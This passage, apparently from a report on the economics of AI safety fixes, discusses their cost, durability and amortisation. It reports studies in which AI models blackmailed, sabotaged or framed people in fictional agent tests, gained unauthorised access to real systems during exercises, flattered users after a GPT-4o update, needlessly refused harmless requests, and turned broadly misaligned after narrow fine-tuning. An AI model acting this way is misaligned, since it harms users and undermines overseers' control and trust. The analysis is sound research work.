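The 6 percent figure also leaves out people's work. A figure like this would not include the time of OpenAI's 170 clinicians, for example. Anthropic cautioned, as IT之家 reports, that the share does not represent the company's total effort, because safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model. "Safety work" also covers much more than correcting released models, since it can include research on models that do not exist yet. Nobody can calculate the cost of one fix from the 6 percent figure without knowing the total computing, the number of fixes and the share of safety work that went into them.

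### What the fix replaces

Chrysler's alternative to new software was to replace wire harnesses. Instead of fine-tuning a deployed model, an AI developer could retrain it from scratch, withdraw it, or leave it in use and let the harm continue.

Retraining a model from scratch costs much more than fine-tuning it, but the comparison is a poor one for most faults. A new model trained on much the same text would need safety fine-tuning too, so the developer would pay for both. Retraining is a real alternative mainly when the developer wants the model never to have learned something, such as how to make a virus more dangerous, and can remove that material from the training text.

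Withdrawal is more realistic, and Anthropic had to withdraw two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the requirement covered access by any foreign person in the world, including those employed by Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the order. Restricting use by nationality alone was difficult, and Anthropic disabled both models days after launching them, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

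Aaj News' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that the government let some trusted US organisations use Mythos 5 in late June. The government dropped the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, 19 days after the order.

Anthropic may not have retrained Mythos and Fable before the US lifted export controls on them. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributes the decision to added safeguards, which could be new weights, a filter or stricter checks on customers. Aaj News adds that Anthropic agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", which is a promise of continuing work. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick based the decision on a new evaluation of "diversion risks", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.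 Diversion is when a product reaches people who should not have it, and a company can reduce that risk without changing how the product behaves.

Lutnick also wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026). AI researchers use that word for training a model to behave as intended, but nothing in Lutnick's remark implies such training. The episode therefore gives an idea of what a withdrawal involves, but it is not evidence that fine-tuning ended one.

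In addition to whatever the safeguards cost, Anthropic went 19 days without two of its most powerful models. Some customers presumably used its older models instead, so it may have lost less revenue than the two would have earned. Customers who had begun to build on the new models also had costs.

If the developer neither fixes nor withdraws the model, people bear the harm. The August version of ChatGPT's default model was in use for seven weeks before the October update. OpenAI estimates that in a given week about 0.15 percent of users, or 1,500 per million, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Most of them may have received acceptable answers. But the bad answers harmed users and their families first, and that harm would not have appeared in OpenAI's accounts unless someone sued.

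Let H be the harm expected if nothing changes, q the share of it that the fix prevents, F the one-time cost of the fix, C its running cost and W the full cost of withdrawing the model, including the loss to users. The options then cost:

- leaving the model as it is: H
- fixing it: F + C + (1 − q)H
- withdrawing it: W.

As a made-up example, suppose H is $100 million, F is $5 million, C is $1 million and the fix prevents 65 percent of the harm. Fixing the model then costs $41 million, including $35 million of remaining harm. If withdrawing the model would cost $30 million, the developer should withdraw it, even if F and C were zero. If withdrawal would cost $500 million, the developer should fix the model. The fix then saves $59 million compared with leaving the model alone, which is the next best option. The $459 million saving compared with withdrawal overstates its value.

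Putting a dollar value on H is hard when the harm includes suicides, and a developer has an incentive to choose a low one. A government order changes the calculation. Before 12 June, Anthropic could have left Fable and Mythos as they were. Afterwards, it needed a licence to lawfully offer them to foreign users, so a safeguard's value to the company also depended on how much sooner it brought the models back.

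## Whether a safety fix is paid for only once

OpenAI trained its October 2025 correction to ChatGPT once and then copied the new weights to its servers. For that to count as non-recurring engineering, four premises have to hold:

1. The fault is bounded, so the developer can find all of it and knows when the work is finished.
2. The correction lasts.
3. The correction causes no new fault.
4. The model stays in use long enough for the correction to repay its cost.

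If one of them fails, the developer either pays again or pays once for something it barely gets to use.

### Where the fault ends

Chrysler's fault had clear limits and the company had a list of the affected cars, whereas nobody has a complete list of harmful requests. A developer can train a model on 10,000 of them, but people can word a request in more ways than anyone could write down, and the developer will not have thought of some dangerous subjects. Users also adapt to safeguards, so next year's harmful requests may differ from those in this year's training data.

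Some faults in AI models are narrow enough to correct directly, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a single jailbreak. The Anthropic study itself examined a broader fault. In fictional tests, Claude Sonnet 4 acted as an agent, able to use software tools, and could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22 percent of the time. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model behaved well reduced the rate only to 15 percent. When the training answers also explained the model's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

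Training on scenarios very close to the blackmail test did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate, broader audit. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios of this kind. The model's blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike the training. A developer that looked only at the blackmail test would have thought the work was finished.

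Anthropic had similar trouble finding the extent of a fault in 2026, after its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. After a fourth turned up, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

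Anthropic had not anticipated the incidents in its tests before release. It had never given a model an exercise with mixed signs of being real and no permitted solution, so it added one. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, misbehaved about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic looked for a single root cause of the models' biased reasoning, like the bad crimp in Chrysler's case, and did not find one.

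### Weights stay the same, but uses change

A model's weights do not degrade with age, unlike a bad crimp, whose electrical resistance can drift over time. The same file will produce the same probabilities for the same text in ten years as it does today, so a safety correction stored in it will last as long as nobody changes the file.

People may start using the model for new things, though. Kutasov and colleagues trace much of Claude 4's misbehaviour as an agent to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat. This training was good enough when people mostly chatted with the models but became inadequate once the models used tools, even though its effects had not worn off.

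OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that people had also begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of a year earlier. An answer that would be harmless to someone planning a holiday can do a lot of harm when the person is deciding whether to leave a marriage.

Expectations can also rise while use stays the same. OpenAI used to track problems such as made-up answers mainly to measure progress, and from May 2025 it treated them as possible reasons to block a launch. An unchanged model that passed under the old rule could fail under the new one.

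Further training can accidentally weaken a safety fix because it changes the model's weights. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model can lose some of its safety training when a company adapts it to its own business, even if the company's data contain nothing harmful. Later training by the developer does not always have this effect. In Anthropic's experiments, the safety improvements survived subsequent reinforcement learning, and the models' behaviour continued to improve.

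### The update that made ChatGPT flatter people

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI intended the update to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data, not to fix a safety problem. But the update used the same kind of training as a safety fix, and a safety fix could go wrong in the same way.

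During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer on several signals, such as whether it is correct, safe and popular with users, and gives each signal a weight. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and the update's other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Suppose, for example, that an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. The honest answer wins by 7.2 to 6.6 if the main signal counts for 80 percent of the total, but the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6 if the two signals count equally. Developers can therefore reward flattery unintentionally by giving user feedback more weight.

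OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. The new model did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users, who liked it. Users' approval is a weak test for flattery, because people tend to like being flattered. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for flattery, and the company decided to release the model.

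OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. By Sunday 27 April it could see something was wrong, and that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Restoring old weights costs very little for a hosted model because it needs no new training, but it also removes any improvements the update made. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI told users it was still testing new fixes. Experts told the magazine that flattery had no easy fix, and that fully dealing with it would take larger changes to how companies train models.

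OpenAI then added tests for flattery to its release process and said it would block a launch over bad behaviour even if users in a trial liked the model. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its automated tests, and let volunteers try some updates early. Designing a flattery test is mostly a one-time job, but OpenAI has to run it and review the results for every later release. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so it would have needed these checks every two or three months.

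### Emergent misalignment

Training on one narrow task can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated ones. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security weakness. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called "emergent misalignment".

How often it happened depended on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the often-quoted rate of 20 percent comes from eight questions the original team chose afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6 percent.

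Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and found the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. They suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, including nasty ones, and that training on bad answers lowers the loss by strengthening a character who would give them, along with that character's other habits. The team found a pattern in GPT-4o's internal calculations that corresponds to a "toxic persona". Strengthening the pattern made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

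Models become misaligned in this way mostly after training on bad data. When Wang and colleagues trained on correct answers in the same subjects, the models did not become misaligned. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports misaligned answers at rates of 17 to 35 percent after training on bad data, and only rarely after training on good data. Safety fine-tuning is supposed to use good answers, so these experiments are mainly a reason to check the data. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, the effect appeared when a quarter of the health answers were wrong, but for code it took three quarters.

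The effect also varies widely between models. Schreiber and Goldstein found it in GPT-4o, but it appeared consistently in only two of 12 open-weight models, both with more than 200 billion weights. It usually developed late in training, after the model had learned most of the task. In five of the seven training runs that produced it, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90 percent of what the model had learned about the task.

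Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open-weight models on 13 harmful or faulty sets of training data. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and calculated each change as

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

A rise from 20 to 60 percent, for example, is a shift of 0.5, because 60 is halfway from 20 to 100. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost some of its ability, which may account for part of its shift. The two newest models had the smallest shifts, which is encouraging, although Qwen's may be small because this kind of fine-tuning barely affects its unusual design. Model size made no clear difference, but all eight models had well under 200 billion weights.

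Their results also show that a short test can miss a fault. Models they trained on insecure code gave, on average, no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, but had a shift of 0.18 in discrimination.

Repairing a misaligned model can take little data, but the repair may be incomplete. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned from insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of good code, after which only 0.1 percent of its answers were misaligned. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tried a similar repair with up to 10,000 examples of good chat, and the model then did well on the standard questions. But when they added a system prompt asking for answers formatted as Python strings, which resembled the insecure-code training, the model gave misaligned answers to the same questions 0.41 percent of the time, about ten times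 the rate without the prompt. That rate is small, but a developer who relied on the standard questions would have missed the problem and might have to pay for a second repair later.

### Side effects of correcting one trait

The insecure-code experiments start from deliberately bad training, so they are weak evidence of how often a well-meant correction goes wrong. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to a real fix, a method meant to stop a model from picking up an unwanted trait during fine-tuning. They trained three small models on answers that displayed the trait while artificially adding the internal pattern that goes with it, then removed the pattern. Because the pattern was already present during training, there was less pressure on the weights to produce the trait.

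When used against made-up answers, the method had a larger effect on how the model responded to harmful requests. In a standard test, the share of harmful requests that Qwen2.5-7B helped with fell from 72 to 4 percent, while its rate of made-up answers stayed above 70 percent. The safety tests used only harmful requests, so they could not show whether the model had also started refusing harmless ones.

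Using the method against flattery had smaller and less consistent effects. Llama-3.1-8B complied with harmful requests slightly more often, with the rate rising from 8.2 to 11.9 percent. Qwen2.5-14B improved on one safety test and got worse on another, where its compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42 to 59 percent. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Scores on a general knowledge test moved by less than five percentage points, so a developer that checked only for lost ability would have missed all of these changes.

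More testing helps, but test results are noisy. Fraser and colleagues found surprisingly large differences in safety results after making trivial changes to how they fine-tuned a model. A developer may therefore need to train and test a fix several times to tell whether a change in the results is a side effect of the fix or chance.

### How long a model stays in service

Even a perfect correction stops being useful when the developer retires the model. OpenAI and Anthropic publish the dates when they stop offering each model to software developers. The table pairs those dates, taken from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's list as they stood in late 2026, with the dates in the models' names, which are roughly when the models came out.

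| Model | Date in name | End of service | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 21 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 1 April 2027 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19 February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 12 |
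| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 |

A service life of a year or two is short compared with a car's. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic attributes its retirement of old models to the cost and complexity of keeping them available. When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down customers' fine-tuned versions of it, so a customer that paid for its own safety fix loses the fix too.

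A model usually spends much less time as its developer's leading product than it stays available. GPT-5.1 is dated less than six weeks after OpenAI's October 2025 correction. Anthropic lists the earliest date it might retire each current model, which seems to be a year after release. If so, the listed dates imply that it released five Opus models between February and September 2026, about one every two months. Customers can stay with an older model, but many will move to a newer one, and fewer people will then benefit from a fix to the old one.

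In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), who work with the research group Epoch AI, asked whether GPT-5 earned back its development cost. They treat GPT-5's life as the four months before GPT-5.2 replaced it as OpenAI's leading model. They estimate that OpenAI took in about $6 billion in that time and spent about $4 billion running its models, which left a gross profit of about $2 billion, or $500 million a month. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5 came out, and at that rate it would have needed ten months to earn the money back.

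These figures cover all of OpenAI's products, because the company does not publish accounts for each model. Sevilla and colleagues also acknowledge that their choice of four months of research spending is somewhat arbitrary. Still, competition clearly shortens the time a developer has to recover its money. Sevilla and colleagues compare leading models to infrastructure that loses value quickly.

A safety fix costs far less than a new model, so it can repay its cost much sooner. Let F be the one-time cost of the fix, h the harm it prevents each month and c its monthly running cost. Then

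months to repay = F / (h − c).

Suppose a fix costs $5 million, prevents $2.1 million of harm a month and costs $100,000 a month to run. It repays its initial cost in two and a half months. Its net benefit is $3 million if the model is in heavy use for four months, and $27 million if heavy use lasts 16 months. A fix for a serious and common fault can therefore be worth paying for even if the model never makes a profit. The short life of models matters more for rare or mild faults, where the monthly benefit of a fix is small.

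### What carries over to the next model

After a developer retires a model, the examples, written guidelines, tests and software made for it can all help with the next one. On this view, much of the spending on a safety fix buys a lasting asset, and dividing it over the life of a single model makes the fix look more expensive than it is. Sevilla and colleagues make the same point about research and development in general, since the work on GPT-5 probably helps with later models.

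Anthropic's experience supports this argument. When its chat-based safety training turned out to be too narrow for agents, the company did not have to start again. Kutasov and colleagues kept the users' requests from existing training exercises and added descriptions of software tools and more varied system prompts. Although the requests did not require the tools, training on the altered exercises substantially reduced misbehaviour in the agent tests.

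Developers can also apply what they learn from one fix to the next. The same team found that a small set of conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical problem worked as well as a set of artificial test scenarios 28 times its size, and did better in a broader assessment of the model's behaviour. A developer that knows this can spend less on examples next time, even if it writes all of them from scratch.

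But some of the assets lose their value. Anthropic generated tens of thousands of the artificial scenarios but used them to train only two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. One of its scoring models was also poor at identifying good behaviour in the agent scenarios, so using it to choose training examples gave worse results than a simpler filter. An old scoring model may need retraining before it can help with a new kind of fault.

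Customers who make their own corrections can also lose the tools they use. OpenAI scheduled its service for building and running tests to close on 30 November 2026 and told customers to move to another product. From January 2027, existing customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs on its self-service platform. They can keep their examples and test questions but will need another service to use them.

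All of this suggests that a useful share of the spending carries over, but the size of that share is unclear. Developers do not seem to publish a figure, and it probably differs a lot between types of work. A list of test questions can last for years, while the computing time for a training run cannot be reused.

### One fix and a stream of fixes

A single correction can meet all four premises if the developer finds a narrow fault, corrects it, checks for side effects and keeps the model in service long enough to benefit. Such a correction is a one-time cost in the ordinary sense. But another fault, use or model will usually require another correction, much as Chrysler kept issuing new software for the same gearbox.

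Let k be the number of fixes, F the cost of the first one and s the share of that cost that each later fix saves by reusing earlier work. The fixes then cost

F + (k − 1)(1 − s)F.

Each fix should also leave behind a test, so that the developer can check at every later release that the fault has not come back. If running one test costs t, the first release costs t, the second costs 2t, and so on. After k releases the tests have cost

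t × k(k + 1)/2.

The table uses invented figures for illustration. In it, the first fix costs $5 million, and running one test for one release costs $100,000, including the time people spend reviewing the results.

| | 1 fix | 6 fixes | 12 fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes, if nothing carries over | $5.0m | $30.0m | $60.0m |
| Fixes, if half carries over | $5.0m | $17.5m | $32.5m |
| Fixes, if 80 percent carries over | $5.0m | $10.0m | $16.0m |
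| Added cost of repeating the tests | $0.1m | $2.1m | $7.8m |

With 80 percent reuse, 12 fixes cost little more than three made from scratch. The total still rises with each fix, because reuse makes fixes cheaper but doesn't end the need for them. Doubling the number of fixes from six to 12 also nearly quadruples the cost of testing, which in the cheapest case reaches about a third of the total. A developer could save money by dropping old tests, but that risks letting an old fault return.

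If the 12 fixes take three years and half of the work carries over, the developer spends $40.3 million, or about $13 million a year. It would be sensible to budget for that as a standing maintenance expense, like the 6 percent of research computing that Anthropic reported for safety work. The cost is recurring but mostly fixed, because very little of it depends on how many people use the model.

The right cost figure depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether to correct a known fault should compare the cost of that fix with the harm it would prevent, and can ignore the money already spent on earlier fixes. A developer deciding whether to release a model at all should count the cost of all the fixes the model is likely to need, and $5 million would be a serious underestimate.

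## Dividing the cost when copies are almost free

A carmaker calculates the cost of a fix per unit by dividing the total cost by the number of cars. An AI model costs almost nothing to copy, so it is less obvious what to divide by. Economists studied costs of this kind long before language models existed, mostly for inventions, books and software.

### The economics of information

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Kenneth Arrow (1962) pointed out that passing on information often costs very little. When it costs nothing, the most efficient policy is to give the information to everyone who can use it. But a firm that expects to give its discoveries away cannot recover the cost of its research, so it will do too little research. Arrow also noted that information is hard to sell, because buyers cannot judge its value until they have it, and by then they no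 longer need to pay.

Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) made nonrival goods part of a theory of economic growth. A good is nonrival if one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else, and excludable if its owner can stop others from using it. Model weights are nonrival because a thousand servers can run the same weights at once. The weights of a hosted model are excludable, but those of an open-weight model mostly are not. Servers are rival because a processor working on one answer is not free to work on another.

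Romer showed why ordinary competition cannot pay for a nonrival good. Let A be the weights, X the number of servers and F(A, X) the number of answers they produce together. Doubling the servers doubles the answers without a second training run:

F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X).

Suppose a server costs $1,000 a day and produces a million answers. If several firms can run equally good weights, competition pushes the price towards a tenth of a cent per answer. At that price, revenue covers only the servers and leaves nothing to pay for training. A developer can therefore recover the cost of training only if it can charge more than its marginal cost.

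So the one-time cost matters even when copies are free. When the marginal cost is near zero, the average cost keeps falling as more copies are sold. The chip in the earlier example could never cost less than $5, but a digital product with the same $10 million development cost averages $100 a copy for 100,000 copies, $1 for 10 million and one cent for a billion. The largest seller therefore has a big advantage, and a small one may never recover its development cost.

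In *Information Rules* (1998), Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian give the example of telephone directories on CD. In 1986 the telephone company Nynex charged $10,000 for a disc of New York listings. Competitors then compiled their own, and by the late 1990s a directory cost $20 or less. Each firm had paid to collect the numbers, but customers had little reason to pay more for one list than another. Shapiro and Varian advise sellers to make their product different from their rivals', or to sell several versions at different prices.

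AI developers face some of the same pressure. According to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. The company's adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and charitable donations, was still 15 percent, so competition had not pushed its prices all the way down to cost.

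Anthropic also sells versions. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share an underlying model but have different safeguards, and only customers in trusted programmes can use Mythos. Anthropic can spread the model's development cost over both products. But developers rarely charge separately for a safety fix, so they have to recover its cost through the price of the whole product.

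### Choosing what to count

Suppose a safety fix costs $2 million and the developer has one copy of the corrected weights, so the fix costs $2 million per copy. If an engineer then makes 999 more copies on a spare disk, the cost falls to $2,000 per copy. The developer has saved nothing, because nobody is using the extra copies.

A divisor is useful only if its units bring in revenue or carry risk.

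| Unit | What one more of them changes |
|---|---|
| Weight file | Almost nothing until someone runs it |
| Server running the model | Capacity and the computing bill |
| Customer | Revenue, if customers pay a subscription |
| Conversation | The number of chances for harm |
| Token | Computing, and revenue if customers pay by use |

The right unit for revenue depends on how the developer charges. Sacra reports that Anthropic earned 79 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 from usage-based sales and 21 percent from subscriptions. Revenue from usage-based customers grows with every token, but subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, so each extra conversation within their plan's limits adds cost and no revenue.

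Dividing a cost by the number of customers can mislead because customers differ so much in size. In the year to September 2026, about 11,900 large customers accounted for 74 percent of Anthropic's revenue, and about 40 million smaller ones accounted for the rest. A $2 million fix costs five cents per customer if divided equally. If the cost is divided in proportion to revenue, each large customer's share is about $124 and each small customer's is just over one cent. The second calculation is more useful for setting prices because it assigns most of the cost to the customers who provide most of the revenue.

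The people at risk may be different from those who bring in the revenue. A company that uses a model to write software brings in a lot of revenue but few conversations about suicide or delusions. For a fault like the one OpenAI corrected in October 2025, it is best to divide the cost by the number of messages in which the fault could appear. Over 20 billion messages, the $2 million comes to a hundredth of a cent per message. But if only one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI estimated, the fix could help in just 2 million of them, at $1 each. The developer should compare that dollar with the average harm the fix prevents per message of this kind.

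### Copying a model and running it

Unlike copying a model, running it costs money every time. A model can read a whole request in one pass but has to write its answer token by token. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) explains that the processor has to read the entire model from memory again for each new token. This is why writing is priced higher than reading. Sacra lists Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written.

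Even the cost of reading the model's weights is partly shared. PitchBook notes that companies process requests in batches, so one reading of the weights produces a token for each of many users. If a reading costs one unit and the batch contains 50 requests, the cost per request is a fiftieth of a unit. An answer therefore costs much less on a busy server than on a quiet one.

In early 2025, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that their safety filters added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model. The filters screened both requests and answers for dangerous material, such as help with chemical weapons. They also increased refusals in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

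*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a second version that was much cheaper to run. A light check screens every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a filter that needs more computing. Some of the checking reuses calculations the model has already made to write its answer. Anthropic put the added computing at about 1 percent, and the new system refused 0.05 percent of real traffic. The developers had spent more once on design to spend less on every query, so the improved filter is a good example of non-recurring engineering.

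Over-refusal has a cost even if the safeguard, like fine-tuning, uses no extra computing, because users lose something each time the model declines a harmless request. Let ρ be the extra share of requests that the model needlessly refuses and ℓ the average loss from one refusal. The cost per query is then

ρ × ℓ.

If a needless refusal costs five cents in wasted time or lost business, an extra 0.38 percent of refusals costs about 0.02 cents per query. At 0.05 percent, the cost falls to 0.0025 cents. These figures overstate the loss because they treat every extra refusal as a mistake, and some of the requests were presumably dangerous. Over 20 billion queries, the two rates would mean 76 million and 10 million extra refusals. Most of the loss falls on users, and the developer notices it mainly when they complain or leave.

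Turning away customers who break the rules also costs money. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. Much of that revenue may be unrelated to dangerous requests, because commercial terms cover many other things. Still, a company gives up some revenue for as long as it enforces its rules, and the amount grows with its sales.

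### A $2 million fix over 20 billion queries

Suppose the $2 million fix also adds $0.0001 to the cost of each query. That is a hundredth of a cent, which sounds negligible. If F is the one-time cost, c the added cost per query and Q the number of queries, the total is

F + cQ,

and the running part overtakes the one-time part when Q is greater than F/c. Here that happens after 20 billion queries.

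| Queries | One-time cost per query | Total running cost | Total cost of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $0.002 | $0.1m | $2.1m |
| 20 billion | $0.0001 | $2m | $4m |
| 200 billion | $0.00001 | $20m | $22m |
| 1 trillion | $0.000002 | $100m | $102m |

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. If each message is one query, ChatGPT would pass 20 billion queries in eight days and a trillion in a little over a year. At a trillion queries, halving the running cost would save $50 million, while eliminating the development cost would save only $2 million. A small company with a million queries a day would need almost 55 years to reach 20 billion and would retire the model long before then, so for that company the same fix is in practice a one-time cost.

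At Sonnet 5.5's prices, a hundredth of a cent pays for the model to read 50 tokens or write ten. The policy patch that Arif and colleagues tested places 50 extra inputs before every request, so a similar patch on a model with Sonnet's prices might add about a hundredth of a cent per request. Those are customer prices, and the developer's own cost is probably lower. Fine-tuning can also raise the average cost of a query, even without a filter or patch. For example, a fix might make the model add a sentence of caution to some of its answers, so that the developer pays for an average of ten more tokens per query.

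The real cost of a query also varies with how busy the servers are. Anthropic has committed to pay for a great deal of computing capacity whether it uses it or not. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted $630 billion in such contracts, and the company cannot cancel 70 percent of them by value. Running a filter on servers that Anthropic has already reserved adds almost nothing to the bill when they have spare capacity. When the servers are full, the filter takes capacity away from paying customers, or the company has to rent more at short notice.

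Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing capacity in the third quarter of 2026 and said it cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A developer that plans to keep a filter for years should count the cost of reserving capacity for it, even if it has spare capacity today.

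### What AI companies spend on development and on serving

Epoch AI compared Anthropic's spending with that of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The table gives its figures in millions of dollars and as shares of each company's total expenses.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
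| Computing for research and development | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
| Computing to serve users | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| Staff and other costs | 2,900 (30%) | 134 (43%) | 120 (38%) |

For every dollar spent on computing to serve users, Anthropic spent about $1.50 on computing for research and development, MiniMax $3.70 and Z.ai $20. Serving took a larger share of Anthropic's spending, as expected given its far higher revenue. All three spent more on development than on serving, so they resemble Shapiro and Varian's publishers. But they have to keep developing new models, so their development cost recurs every year.

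The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from the prospectuses for their January 2026 share sales. The figures for Anthropic come from press reports, and Epoch AI calls those figures somewhat speculative. For example, it estimated Anthropic's serving costs from a reported gross margin of 40 percent on $4.5 billion of revenue.

Anthropic's share-offering documents allow a rough check of Epoch AI's computing figures. According to Sacra's figures from those documents, compute and infrastructure expense was $4.4 billion for the first nine months of 2025. Revenue in the last quarter was about $2 billion, and Tully says the company earned 67 cents for each dollar of infrastructure costs, which implies another $3 billion. The total of about $7.4 billion is fairly close to the $6.8 billion in Epoch AI's two computing lines. This supports the sum of the two lines but not the way Epoch AI divided it between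 them.

The documents show how quickly the balance changed in 2026. The first two rows below use figures from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and the third uses figures from Sacra.

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure expense | Expense per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | $1.163bn | $2.334bn | $2.01 |
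| January–June 2026 | $16.286bn | $8.945bn | $0.55 |
| July–September 2026 | $16.956bn | $9.863bn | $0.58 |

Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold, while its computing costs grew not quite fourfold. Those costs would also have grown 14-fold if all the computing had gone to customers and each dollar of sales had needed as much of it as before. Part of the difference is probably development spending that did not have to rise with sales, but cheaper serving must explain some of it. Measured by quarter, computing costs fell even more steeply relative to revenue, from $2.51 per dollar of revenue at the start of 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The ratio rose again in the third quarter, when Anthropic bought a lot of computing at short notice.

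None of this gives the cost of serving users in 2026. Sacra warns that the compute and infrastructure line includes spending beyond answering customers' requests, so subtracting it from revenue does not give a gross margin. It also can't be used to calculate the cost of an average query.

Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of a $2.7 billion serving bill is still good enough to give an idea of scale. A filter that added 23.7 percent to that bill would have cost about $640 million a year, and one that added 1 percent would have cost $27 million. Anthropic did not run these filters on every model, so neither figure is its actual spending, but both are far more than $510,000, the higher estimate for the time of OpenAI's 170 clinicians. For a large hosted service, the design of a safeguard that runs on every query can matter much more than the cost of developing it.

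### Amortisation in company accounts

Accountants use "amortisation" more narrowly than engineers do. A company can expense a cost, which means charging all of it against profit as it arises. Or it can capitalise the cost, which means recording it as an asset and then amortising it, by charging part of it against profit in each period of the asset's useful life.

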